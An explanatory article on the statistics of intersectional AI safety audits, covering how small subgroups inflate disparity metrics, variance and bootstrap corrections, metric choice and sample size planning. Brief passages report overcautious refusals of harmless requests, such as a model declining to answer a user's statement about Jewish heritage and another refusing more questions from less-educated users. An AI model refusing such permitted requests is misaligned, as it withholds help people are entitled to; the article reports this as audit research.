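# Spurious disparities in intersectional safety audits of AI systems, and how far permutation tests correct them

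## What an intersectional audit measures and how it can mislead

An intersectional safety audit tests whether an AI system serves some groups worse than others, where each group is defined by a combination of traits, such as age, gender and ethnicity. The audit may measure unsafe responses, refusals of harmless requests or ordinary errors. The traits may belong to the users or to the people a decision concerns, such as patients or loan applicants. They may also describe a type of user, such as a teenager in a suicidal crisis.

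Intersectional audits can mislead because every added trait multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer cases in each, and rates in small groups vary widely by chance. Even a system that treats everyone alike will show large gaps between some groups. One safeguard is the permutation test. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the group labels at random across the cases and checks whether the gap in the real data is larger than the gaps that shuffling produces.

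A *cell* is the set of cases that share one combination of traits, such as women over 60. A *disparity* is a difference between groups in a performance or safety measure. A *summary metric* combines the results of all cells into one number, such as the highest rate minus the lowest. Small cells tend to increase that number. *Subgroup inflation* is the amount by which an audit's reported disparity exceeds the true one because the cells are small and there are many comparisons.

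Two audits from October 2026 show what kind of data such audits use. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a language model played six users in suicidal crisis, at two stages of the crisis, in conversation with eight chatbot configurations. This gave 96 cells of ten conversations each. The main comparisons pooled the six users, which gave 60 conversations per chatbot configuration and stage. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 real users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who also stated their age and gender. A language model judged roughly one in five of the 15,555 health conversations to be high-risk. Only 36 of the Indian users and 21 of the Pakistani users were over 35, and the researchers treat their findings on age only as tendencies.

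Audits split safety results by user mainly because the same answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), advice scored 5 out of 7 for safety when the grader had no information about the user, but 3 when the grader was told that the user was highly vulnerable. Traits can also interact. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that the effect of a simulated user's mental-health vulnerability on a chatbot's replies depended on what the user wanted from the conversation.

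### Why one trait at a time is not enough

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the word "intersectionality" for patterns of discrimination against Black women that neither race nor gender explains alone, as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) recounts. Most audits of language models still examine one identity at a time, according to *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026). The made-up rates of unsafe responses below, for 1,600 conversations, illustrate what such audits can miss.

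| | Ethnic group A | Ethnic group B | Both ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4% (16 of 400) | 12% (48 of 400) | 8% (64 of 800) |
| Women | 12% (48 of 400) | 4% (16 of 400) | 8% (64 of 800) |
| Men and women | 8% (64 of 800) | 8% (64 of 800) | 8% (128 of 1,600) |

An auditor can find no difference between men and women, or between ethnic groups A and B, even though women in group A get unsafe responses three times as often as men in group A and the ratio is reversed in group B. With 400 conversations for each combination of gender and ethnic group, chance would be a poor explanation. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, in the work that introduced subgroup fairness.

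Real data are rarely so symmetrical, but milder versions of this pattern occur. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) examined a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. The model wrongly predicted failure for 0.6% of the women who passed and 1.7% of the men, so women fared better when gender was considered alone. Among Black women the figure was 3.9%, more than twice the 1.5% for white men. Language models can show similar disparities. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested models on questions preceded by short user biographies. Claude 3 Opus, now an old model, refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a less-educated non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography.

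The best-known case of a large combined gap comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that predict a person's gender from a photograph. Existing photo collections contained few darker-skinned women, so the two researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type. Error rates ranged from 20.8% (Microsoft) to 34.7% (IBM) for darker-skinned women, and from 0.0% to 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

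Single-trait comparisons would have revealed part of this. The programs did worse on women than on men by 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points, and worse on darker than on lighter faces by 11.8 to 19.2 points. But the widest gap between two cells was 34.4 points, and darker-skinned women, a fifth of the sample, accounted for at least 61% of each program's errors. The African portraits might have been of poorer quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting. All of Microsoft's errors on those portraits were on darker-skinned women.

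*Gender Shades* had four cells of roughly 270 to 385 people each. Audits with more traits have far less data per cell. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) calculate that a European auditor might face 2,592 groups from combining three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without including age.

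### An invented audit and the statistics it needs

Suppose an auditor collects 2,000 conversations with a chatbot. The users fall into four age bands, two genders and five ethnic groups, which makes 40 cells of 50 conversations each. Suppose also that the chatbot's true rate of unsafe responses is 10% for everyone. No real auditor could know this rate, but assuming it here makes the true disparity zero, so any gap in the results is entirely subgroup inflation.

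At a 10% rate, a cell of 50 conversations should contain five unsafe responses. Some cells will contain two and others nine, just as 50 coin tosses seldom give exactly 25 heads. The difference between the rate in a sample and the true rate is *sampling error*. Its typical size, the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of cases. For one cell that comes to 4.2 percentage points; for all 1,000 conversations with women it is 0.9. (For the darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* it is about three points, tiny beside a gap of 34.)

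To judge a cell, the auditor starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that there is no real difference. Here, that means the cell's true rate is 10%, like everyone else's. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Say a cell contains ten unsafe responses out of 50, a rate of 20%. If the true rate is 10%, ten or more will occur about 2.5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.025. By convention, auditors flag a result when its p-value is below 0.05, which in the invented audit means every cell with ten or more unsafe responses.

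A *false positive* is a flag on a cell that does not really differ. *Power* is the probability that the test flags a cell that does differ. If one cell's true rate were 20%, twice the rate in every other cell, it would reach the cut-off of ten only about 56% of the time, so the auditor would miss the doubled risk in nearly half of such audits. Correcting for the number of cells lowers power further.

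Testing more cells raises the chance of a false positive. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of wrongly flagging at least one cell. With 40 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false positive, it is 87%. In the invented audit it is 63%, because conversations are counted in whole numbers and the cut-off of ten flags only 2.5% of cells with no real disparity. Either way, an auditor who tests the cells one by one will probably report a disparity in a chatbot that has none. Rahul and colleagues test 738 pairs of identity values and aim for a family-wise error rate of 5%. A more lenient target is the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of wrong flags among all flags. An auditor who accepts a rate of 10% and flags 20 cells should expect about two of them to be mistakes.

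Many auditors simply pick a threshold, say ten percentage points, and call any larger gap unfair. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that this treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. The rule flags noise in small groups and misses modest but well-supported gaps in large ones.

### Two ways to be wrong

An auditor can report a gap that does not exist, which does harm when somebody acts on it. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) includes an experiment on German credit data with 500 people in the training set and 32 combined groups, or about 16 people per group. Almost none of the gaps between groups passed a significance test. A training method that held back its penalty on gaps that failed the test kept the model's log loss, a measure of prediction error, at about 0.53. When the researchers penalised every gap instead,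 the log loss rose to about 0.69, the score of a model that has learned nothing useful and gives every applicant a 50% chance. Applicants would have received worse decisions, and no group stood to gain much.

When an audit of a chatbot raises a false alarm, a likely response is to make the chatbot more cautious toward the flagged group. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives an example of excess caution, though not necessarily one caused by a false alarm. Given the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity", Llama-3-8B declined to respond on the grounds that it might offend somebody.

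An audit can also miss a real gap, in which case the people in that cell continue to be harmed. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested how language models rank the urgency of emergency patients, using pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's gender. For Gemini 3 Flash, the ratio of underrated women to underrated men was 0.91 among patients aged 18 to 44, 1.66 among those aged 45 to 64, and 2.13 among those 65 and older. A single ratio for all ages would obscure this difference, and if the pattern holds in practice, older women wait too long for care.

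Small cells make such misses likely, sometimes before any test is run. Herlihy and colleagues describe a set of 5,000 diabetes patients of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and 6 are Hispanic women over 80. They write that evaluators often drop groups that small or merge them into "other". A group that is kept may still be too small to test usefully. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system turns down 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before a test can detect that the system disadvantages it, even if the system turns down every member. For a smaller group, a result of "no significant disparity" reflects the sample size and does not show that the system is fair.

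A stricter cut-off means fewer false alarms but more missed harms, and only more data reduces both. Which error the auditor should fear more depends partly on who carries the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who presumes the system fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist", who presumes it unfair until the data show that it performs well enough for every group. Suppose the invented audit requires that no cell's unsafe rate exceed 15%. A cell with five unsafe responses out of 50 has an observed rate of 10%, but the data are compatible with anything from about 3% to 17%, so the optimist passes the cell and the pessimist fails it. The optimist's presumption seems reasonable for a film recommender. It is much harder to defend for a chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers, because a lack of data about a group would count in the developer's favour.

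### The order of the work

Before seeing any results, the auditor chooses the cells, the disparity measure and the sample size, since a cell picked because it looks bad will look bad in the test too. The auditor then calculates the rates and gaps with their sampling error, corrects for the number of comparisons, and runs a permutation baseline, which is the distribution of the disparity measure under shuffled labels. The baseline shows how large a gap chance alone would produce with these cells. If a gap survives, the auditor can test for an interaction, meaning an effect of the combined traits beyond the sum of their separate effects. Finally, the auditor estimates and reports the cells that remain uncertain. An auditor of a language model also has to decide, before shuffling, whether to shuffle users, conversations or prompts, because ten conversations with one person are not ten independent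 cases.

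## How chance alone produces gaps between small groups

The standard error of a rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If each unsafe response scores 1 and each safe response scores 0, the average score is the rate *p*. An unsafe response then lies 1 − *p* above the average, and a safe one lies *p* below it. The variance, meaning the average squared distance from the average, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent cases add, so the number of unsafe responses among *n* conversations has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the square root of this is the standard error.

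For a cell of 50 conversations in the invented audit, the variance of the observed rate is 0.1 × 0.9 / 50 = 0.0018. The standard error is the square root of that, about 4.2 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many conversations, or 200 in the cell.

The *n* in the formula counts only the cases used to calculate the rate. If the auditor measures refusals of harmless requests, and only 20 of a cell's 50 requests are harmless, the standard error at a 10% refusal rate is 6.7 points. If none are harmless, the cell has no refusal rate. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) counted how often 21 common measures are undefined for this kind of reason. Unlike accuracy, which always has a value, the true positive rate (the share of actual positives that a system identifies) is undefined in a group without positives.

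### The expected gap between the highest and lowest cell

Suppose the auditor compares only men and women, with 1,000 conversations each. Both observed rates will probably be slightly off the true 10%, and on average they will differ from each other by 1.128 standard errors, or 1.1 points. With more groups, the gap between the highest and lowest rates grows, because each extra group is another opportunity for an unusually high or low result. *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*, a reference table from the statistical software company Minitab, gives the average gap in standard errors for up to 50 groups, assuming that the rates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. It is 3.078 for ten groups and 4.322 for forty. The invented audit, with its 40 cells and a standard error of 4.2 points, should therefore show a gap of about 18 points between its highest and lowest cells, even though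 the chatbot treats everyone alike.

The same 2,000 conversations produce very different gaps depending on how the auditor splits them:

| Split | Groups | Conversations per group | Standard error (points) | Expected gap, highest minus lowest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Age | 4 | 500 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Ethnic group | 5 | 400 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Age and gender | 8 | 250 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
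| Gender and ethnic group | 10 | 200 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| Age and ethnic group | 20 | 100 | 3.0 | 11.2 |
| All three traits | 40 | 50 | 4.2 | 18.3 |

The expected gap grows seventeenfold from the top row to the bottom row. The smaller groups account for a factor of about 4.5 and the larger number of groups for a factor of about 3.8. More data therefore reduces the expected gap but does not eliminate it. With 40,000 conversations, 1,000 in each of the 40 cells, the auditor should still expect a gap of about four points.

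The bell curve may be a poor approximation for cells this small. Briscoe and colleagues use a common rule of thumb that both *np* and *n*(1 − *p*) should be at least 5, and a cell with five expected unsafe responses only just passes. Here the approximation is easy to check against the exact probabilities for whole numbers of conversations, which give an expected gap of 17.9 points. In a typical run, the worst cell has ten unsafe responses out of 50 (20%) and the best has one (2%). If any gap above ten points counted as unfair, this chatbot would fail more than 99 audits out of 100.

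The approximation causes more serious errors when auditors use it to put error bars on single cells. If a cell has no unsafe responses, its estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/50), or zero, which would mean that 50 safe conversations prove the chatbot never fails. These error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the bell curve for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such error bars are usually far too small for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred cases, and they recommend alternatives, including Bayesian methods.

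### What unequal cells add

Cells in real audits differ in size. Suppose 20 of the 40 cells have 90 conversations each and the other 20 have 10, for the same total of 2,000. The standard error is 3.2 points in the large cells and 9.5 in the small ones, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest rates rises from 18 points to about 30. Nearly every time, at least one small cell has no unsafe responses, and about three times in four another has three or more, so the highest and lowest rates usually both occur in small cells.

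People have long misread this pattern. Wainer's *The Most Dangerous Equation* (2007) describes a map of kidney cancer in US counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural, and often next to each other. Both groups have small populations, and in a county of 100 people, a single death makes the difference between one of the lowest rates in the country and one of the highest. Someone who saw only the low rates might credit clean air and fresh food. Test scores show the same pattern. Among 1,662 Pennsylvania schools, the smallest 3% accounted for six of the 50 with the best fifth-grade scores, four times their share, and nine of the 50 with the worst. Advocates of small schools had looked only at the top of the list, and foundations spent heavily on splitting up large schools.

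A single person can distort an audit's results. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that a system's accuracy for a group of one is either 0 or 100%. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) shows this problem in COMPAS, a set of records on whether criminal defendants reoffended. The test set of 1,235 people included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. For one model, the largest gap in error rates between racial groups was 1.000, the worst value possible, but it was 0.296 when groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded.

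The tiny groups, which held only eight of the 1,235 people, also made a working correction look harmful. Narla applied a standard correction to a logistic regression model, adjusting its decision thresholds to even out how often it labels each group high-risk. The gap between groups rose from 0.545 to 0.714 when all groups were included, but fell from 0.385 to 0.187 among groups of at least 30 people.

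Dropping small groups is a poor general remedy, though. It hides some of the people an intersectional audit exists to protect, and even a cell of 30 with a 10% rate has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. *Intersecting Groups*, a page in the user guide for the fairness toolkit Fairlearn, strongly advises reporting the number of cases in every intersection next to its results. This is easy and lets readers spot the cell of seven, but they still have to guess how much of the gap its small size explains.

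### Why summary metrics run high

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the problem extends well beyond the highest-minus-lowest gap. They collected the summary metrics in use in research papers and software and tested whether each gives the right answer on average. All of them came out too high. In the invented audit, where every true disparity is zero, exact or nearly exact calculation gives these values:

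| Summary metric | True value | Typical value in the invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate minus lowest | 0 | 18 points |
| Highest rate divided by lowest | 1 | about 10 |
| Largest distance of any cell from the mean | 0 | 10 points |
| Average distance of cells from the mean | 0 | 3.3 points |
| Variance of the rates | 0 | 18 squared points |

The ratio is especially unstable. In about 19% of such audits, at least one cell has no unsafe responses, so the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. Even when it is defined, a single case can change it greatly. Ghosh and colleagues divide the lowest rate by the highest, so 1 means equality, and report a ratio of 0.036 for their bar exam model across eight groups, without a margin of error. The lowest rate of wrongly predicted failure is 0.2398%, for Asian women, which is the rate that one mistake among 417 women would give. If that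 is where the figure comes from, a second mistake would have doubled the ratio.

The upward bias is easiest to see in the average distance from the mean. An observed rate is as likely to be too high as too low, so its errors cancel over many audits. But distances are never negative, so if a cell's true rate equals the mean, errors of +4 and −4 points both count as a distance of 4, and the average distance is 4 instead of 0.

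This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. For any convex function (one whose graph never bends downward), the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. The absolute value is convex. Let *Y* be a cell's observed rate, *Ȳ* the mean of the observed rates, and μ and μ̄ the corresponding true values. Then the average of |*Y* − *Ȳ*| is at least the true distance, |μ − μ̄|. The maximum of several rates is also convex, so the highest observed rate exceeds the highest true rate on average. By the same argument with signs reversed, the lowest observed rate falls below the lowest true rate on average.

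The inequality gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which depends on how large the noise is relative to the real differences. The bias is largest when those differences are small or zero. If a cell's true value is 30 points from the mean and its standard error is three points, noise almost never moves the estimate across the mean, so the estimated distance has almost no bias.

Lum and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations. They divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, assigned each group a true performance level, drew random results and repeated this 1,000 times. Every metric overestimated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups.

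Traits with many categories therefore tend to look worse than traits with few. In the invented audit, the gap expected from chance alone is 1.1 points for gender and 3.5 for ethnic group. An auditor might report that the chatbot is three times as unequal by ethnicity as by gender, and the developer might focus on ethnicity, even though the whole difference comes from splitting the data five ways instead of two. The number of categories doesn't reliably predict the gap by itself, because a trait with a few categories of very uneven size can be noisier than one with many of similar size.

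### Taking the noise out of the variance

For the variance, unlike the other metrics, Lum and colleagues could derive the exact size of the bias. Each observed rate is a true rate plus a random error, *Y* = μ + *e*. Its distance from the mean is therefore the true distance plus the error's own distance from the average error. Squaring that sum yields the squared true distance, the squared error distance and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because the errors are as likely to be positive as negative whatever the true rate. On average, therefore:

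observed variance = true variance + mean sampling variance

The last term is the squared standard error, averaged over the cells. In the invented audit it is 0.0018, or 18 squared points, while the true variance is zero. If the cells really differed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the true variance would be 9 squared points and the auditor would observe a variance of about 27 on average. Subtracting 18 would recover the 9. With 20 cells of size 90 and 20 of size 10, the mean sampling variance would be 50, so the correction would need to be nearly three times as large.

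The corrected estimate is the observed variance minus the average estimated sampling variance. William Cochran introduced it in 1954, and researchers who pool medical or psychological studies have long used it to judge how much the studies really differ. Because chance can push the result below zero, Lum and colleagues replace negative values with zero. When there is no true disparity, this brings back a small upward bias, which is less than 2 squared points in the invented audit, compared with 18 before the correction. The correction is also less accurate for very small cells, because estimating a cell's sampling variance from its own observed rate gives a value that is too low by a fraction 1/*n* on average. The shortfall is 2% for a cell of 50 and 10% for a cell of ten.

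### Why the bootstrap repeats the bias

An auditor also needs to know how uncertain the corrected number is, and usually estimates this with the bootstrap. From the 50 conversations in each cell, the auditor draws a new sample of 50, putting each conversation back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor recalculates the metric, repeats the process hundreds of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

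Resampling this way inflates disparity metrics. The cell that had ten unsafe responses by chance has a true rate of 10%, but its resamples scatter around its observed rate of 20%. Each resample therefore contains the original sampling error plus new error from the resampling. Lum and colleagues calculate the sampling variance of a resampled rate as 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* − *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*², which is almost exactly double the original. In the invented audit, it comes to 35.6 squared points. Subtracting the usual 18 still leaves about 18, so even the corrected estimator reports a disparity where none exists.

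The *double-corrected* estimator subtracts the larger amount from each resample. To test it, Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups either had 50 members each or ranged from 10 to 90 members, and true accuracy was either 80% for everyone or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. A sound 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of runs.

| Simulated data | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
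|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The top two rows matter most for false alarms because the system treated every group alike. In those rows, the ordinary bootstrap interval missed the truth in all 1,000 runs, so an auditor using it would have reported a statistically significant disparity every time. The double-corrected intervals are somewhat too cautious in the same rows, and they contain the truth slightly less often than they should when both group sizes and accuracy vary. The simulations treat every case as independent, which is not true of an audit with several conversations per user.

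Lum and colleagues then used the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census and is widely used in fairness research. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and compared its results across five racial groups, eight age bands and the 40 combinations. The groups varied greatly in size. White people made up 86% of the test data, while people over 85 made up 0.1%, or roughly 15 people. Small group sizes affect the true positive rate most, because its *n* includes only the people in each group who actually earned more than $50,000.

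With the uncorrected variance, the model's true positive rate appeared to differ across races and across age bands, and the bootstrap intervals excluded zero. With the double correction, the intervals included zero, so the results were compatible with no disparity but also with a real one. Lum and colleagues warn that a small measured value does not guarantee a fair system. The variance also doesn't identify which group fares badly, so an auditor can use it to decide whether to investigate further but not which groups to examine.

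*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a newer metric, the "significant excess", which compares each cell with everyone outside it. The metric counts only the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the gap counts as zero. In the invented audit, a cell with 12 unsafe responses out of 50 has a rate of 24%, about 14 points above everyone else's. The 95% interval for that gap runs from roughly 2 to 26 points, so only 2 points count. This method removes most of the inflation but can miss real harm in small cells. If one cell's true rate were 20%, double that of the others, its significant excess would still be zero in more than half of audits.

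### Choosing among the metrics

The metrics would disagree even with unlimited data, because they measure different things. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) treats every summary metric as a set of choices. The auditor compares each group either with every other group or with the mean, then combines the gaps into one number by taking the largest, adding them up or counting how many exceed a threshold. The auditor may also weight some gaps more heavily.

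The choice of disparity metric matters. Monnier and colleagues constructed four hypothetical sets of results for four groups, each with a lowest rate of 0.1 and a highest of 0.9. In one set, three groups have the same rate and the fourth is far from it. In another, the rates rise in steps. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 0.8 in every set, so it does not distinguish them, and other metrics rank them in conflicting orders.

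Monnier and colleagues also trained seven models on the Adult data and compared true positive rates across ten combinations of sex and race. Each model was the fairest according to at least one metric. One was the fairest when judged by the largest gap between any two groups, but the least fair by every metric that counts gaps above a threshold. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since the rates are calculated from raw counts and several of Adult's racial groups are small. But the metrics also disagreed on 1,000 randomly generated sets of group rates, which have no sampling error. The rank correlation between pairs of metrics (1 means identical rankings) ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. The metrics are likely to agree even less in an audit with 40 cells, which makes it tempting to try several and report the most convenient.

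They advise deciding beforehand which pattern of inequality would be worst in the setting. If the concern is many small inequalities, as it might be with incomes, the sum of all pairwise gaps is a reasonable choice. If the concern is one group bearing a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment, they suggest counting the pairs whose gap exceeds a high threshold. This count, like any other, needs correcting for chance, because about 7% of the 780 pairs of cells in the invented audit, or some 50, differ by more than ten points.

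In their work on subgroup fairness, Kearns and colleagues multiplied each group's gap by its share of the population, which reduces the noise from small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard of fairness as a group gets smaller. If the permitted weighted gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a system that is wrong about every member passes. Collecting more data on a minority can also turn a pass into a fail, which gives developers a reason not to collect it. Monnier and colleagues note that an auditor might instead want to give small groups extra weight, since they may be the most vulnerable, but that amplifies the noise.

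The main concern in a safety audit is often a single badly served subgroup, such as teenagers in crisis. The gap between the highest and lowest subgroups and the largest distance from the mean are suited to detecting this, but they are also among the metrics that chance inflates most. Unlike the variance, neither has a simple formula for subtracting the noise, so an auditor who prefers them has to estimate how large they would be by chance, which can be done by shuffling the group labels.

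## Choosing the groups and the sample size before testing

Before anyone sees a result, the auditor should decide which traits to cross, what to measure, what to compare each cell with, how small a cell may be and how to sample the cases. Each choice has several defensible options, and an auditor who decides after looking at the data can, in good faith, favor the ones that produce a finding. In the invented audit, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the 40 cells for unsafe responses is 63%. If the auditor also checks refusals and factual errors, and each has a similar, independent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one rises to 95%. Trying different age boundaries or comparison groups adds more chances of a false flag, and readers who see only the final version cannot correct for them.

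Auditors can also use the same freedom to hide harm. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that auditors can pick the fairness metric that suits their goals, and urges them to report every metric they tested. Auditors can choose a minimum group size in the same way. In Narla's COMPAS data, requiring at least 30 people per group cut the largest gap by more than two thirds, so anyone who set that minimum after seeing the data could choose how large a gap to report.

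In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test hypotheses stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for patterns to test later. They think most well-known evaluations are exploratory because confirmatory ones are so hard to design. An auditor can do both, as long as they list the confirmatory cells in the plan and label everything else exploratory.

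### Which traits to cross, and how finely

Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, recommend evaluating a system on as many demographic groups as the data identify, because broad categories can hide large differences. "Asian Pacific Islander" covers Hmong, Cambodian, Japanese and Indian people, among others, and "Other" may combine people who share little except that no other category fits them. But they explicitly leave aside the noise in small groups, and that noise is the main reason not to follow their advice fully. Barocas and colleagues think a confirmatory evaluation is most feasible with a few salient groups. Many evaluators choose groups that are already disadvantaged, since worse performance for them may compound existing injustices.

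How finely to split the groups depends on where the auditor expects the harm. Suppose the auditor merges the five ethnic groups within one band of age and gender, turning five cells of 50 into one of 250. The standard error falls from 4.2 points to 1.9. If the chatbot's unsafe rate is five points too high for everyone in the band, merging helps because the gap grows from 1.2 standard errors to 2.6. If the rate is 20 points too high for only one of the five ethnic groups, merging dilutes the gap to four points, which reduces it from 4.7 standard errors to 2.1. In general, merging *k* equal cells divides the standard error by √*k* but divides a gap confined to one cell by *k*.

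Merging groups makes sense where the auditor has some reason to expect similar treatment, such as a shared language or similar questions, but convenience is a poor reason. However many traits an audit combines, Barocas and colleagues advise reporting results for single traits alongside the combinations.

Groups can also differ in ways unrelated to how the system treats them. Barocas and colleagues describe a US government test of face recognition that found more missed matches for Asian people than for Black or white people. The cause may have been a difference between the groups in how much time had passed between the two photographs of each person. In a chatbot audit, teenagers might ask about riskier subjects. The auditor can hold the subject constant, which leaves other subjects untested, or cover the same range of subjects in every cell. Collecting more data doesn't remove this kind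 of false disparity, so the auditor has to deal with it in the design.

### The measure and the comparison group

The choice of measure should depend on the harm. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, choose measures this way for three kinds of hospital software. They compare the share of missed cases across groups for sepsis alarms, where a missed case can be fatal, and for software that predicts readmission to hospital. Mortality forecasts inform conversations with families about end-of-life care, so for these they prioritize calibration, meaning whether the predicted probabilities match how often patients die. For a chatbot, the unsafe-response rate suits users in crisis, but it doesn't count people whose harmless questions the chatbot refuses to answer.

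Barocas and colleagues also prefer error rates to success rates. A rise in unsafe responses from 1% to 2% makes it obvious that twice as many people are affected, but the same change looks trivial when reported as a fall in safe responses from 99% to 98%.

The auditor then needs a comparison group for each cell, usually everyone outside it. In the invented audit, that group has 1,950 conversations, so its sampling error adds little to the cell's own. The standard error of the gap is 4.3 points, compared with 4.2 for the cell alone.

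For a small group, comparing its rate with the overall average gives nearly the same answer as comparing it with everyone else's, as Ferrara and colleagues note. A large group pulls the average toward its own rate, so comparing it with the average understates the difference. White people make up 86% of the Adult test data, so if their rate were ten points away from everyone else's, it would be only 1.4 points away from the average.

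A third option is to compare each group with the best-served one. DCWP, New York City's consumer and worker protection agency, proposed this approach for hiring software, comparing each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. The best result shows what the system can do, and ratios make differences easy to grasp. But with many small cells, the best result is mostly luck. In the invented audit, the lowest cell typically has a rate of 2%, so an average cell at 10% appears five times as dangerous. The auditor can avoid this by naming the reference cell in advance. But that cell still has only 50 conversations, and the standard error of the gap rises to 6.0 points.

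The auditor can also compare each group with a fixed standard, such as the 15% ceiling in the earlier example, instead of with other groups. Himmelreich and colleagues favour this approach, which treats a system as fair if it serves everyone well enough. Under a fixed standard, better service for one group can never make the system look less fair, whereas a gap between groups widens when the best-served group improves and narrows when it deteriorates. However, somebody has to justify the ceiling, and a system with unsafe rates of 5% for one group and 14% for another would pass. I expect most safety auditors to want both a ceiling that no cell may exceed and a comparison of each cell with the rest.

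### The smallest gap the audit can detect

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true gap that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. It follows from the standard error in two steps. A two-sided test at the 5% level flags a cell when its observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces gaps that large only 5% of the time. A cell whose true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors would fall short of that cut-off in half of all audits. To clear it in 80% of audits, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. Therefore:

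minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

For one cell of 50 in the invented audit, this is 2.80 × 4.24, or about 12 points. The auditor could reliably detect a rate of 22%, but not 15%.

That figure assumes a single test. The simplest correction for 40 tests, which the next section explains, divides the 5% level by 40. The cut-off rises from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, and the minimum detectable effect becomes (3.23 + 0.84) × 4.24, or 17.3 points. Including the sampling error of the other 1,950 conversations raises it to 17.5 points.

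| Conversations per cell | Total for 40 cells | Single test (points) | Corrected for 40 tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,000 | 16.8 | 24.4 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 8,000 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| 400 | 16,000 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the formula uses the standard error at a 10% rate, and the standard error is larger in a cell with a higher true rate. For a cell of 50, exact probabilities give a detectable gap of about 14 points for a single test and 20 after correction. The corrected test flags a cell only if it has at least 13 unsafe responses. A cell with double the normal risk would reach 13 in 19% of audits, and would reach the uncorrected cut-off of ten in 56%.

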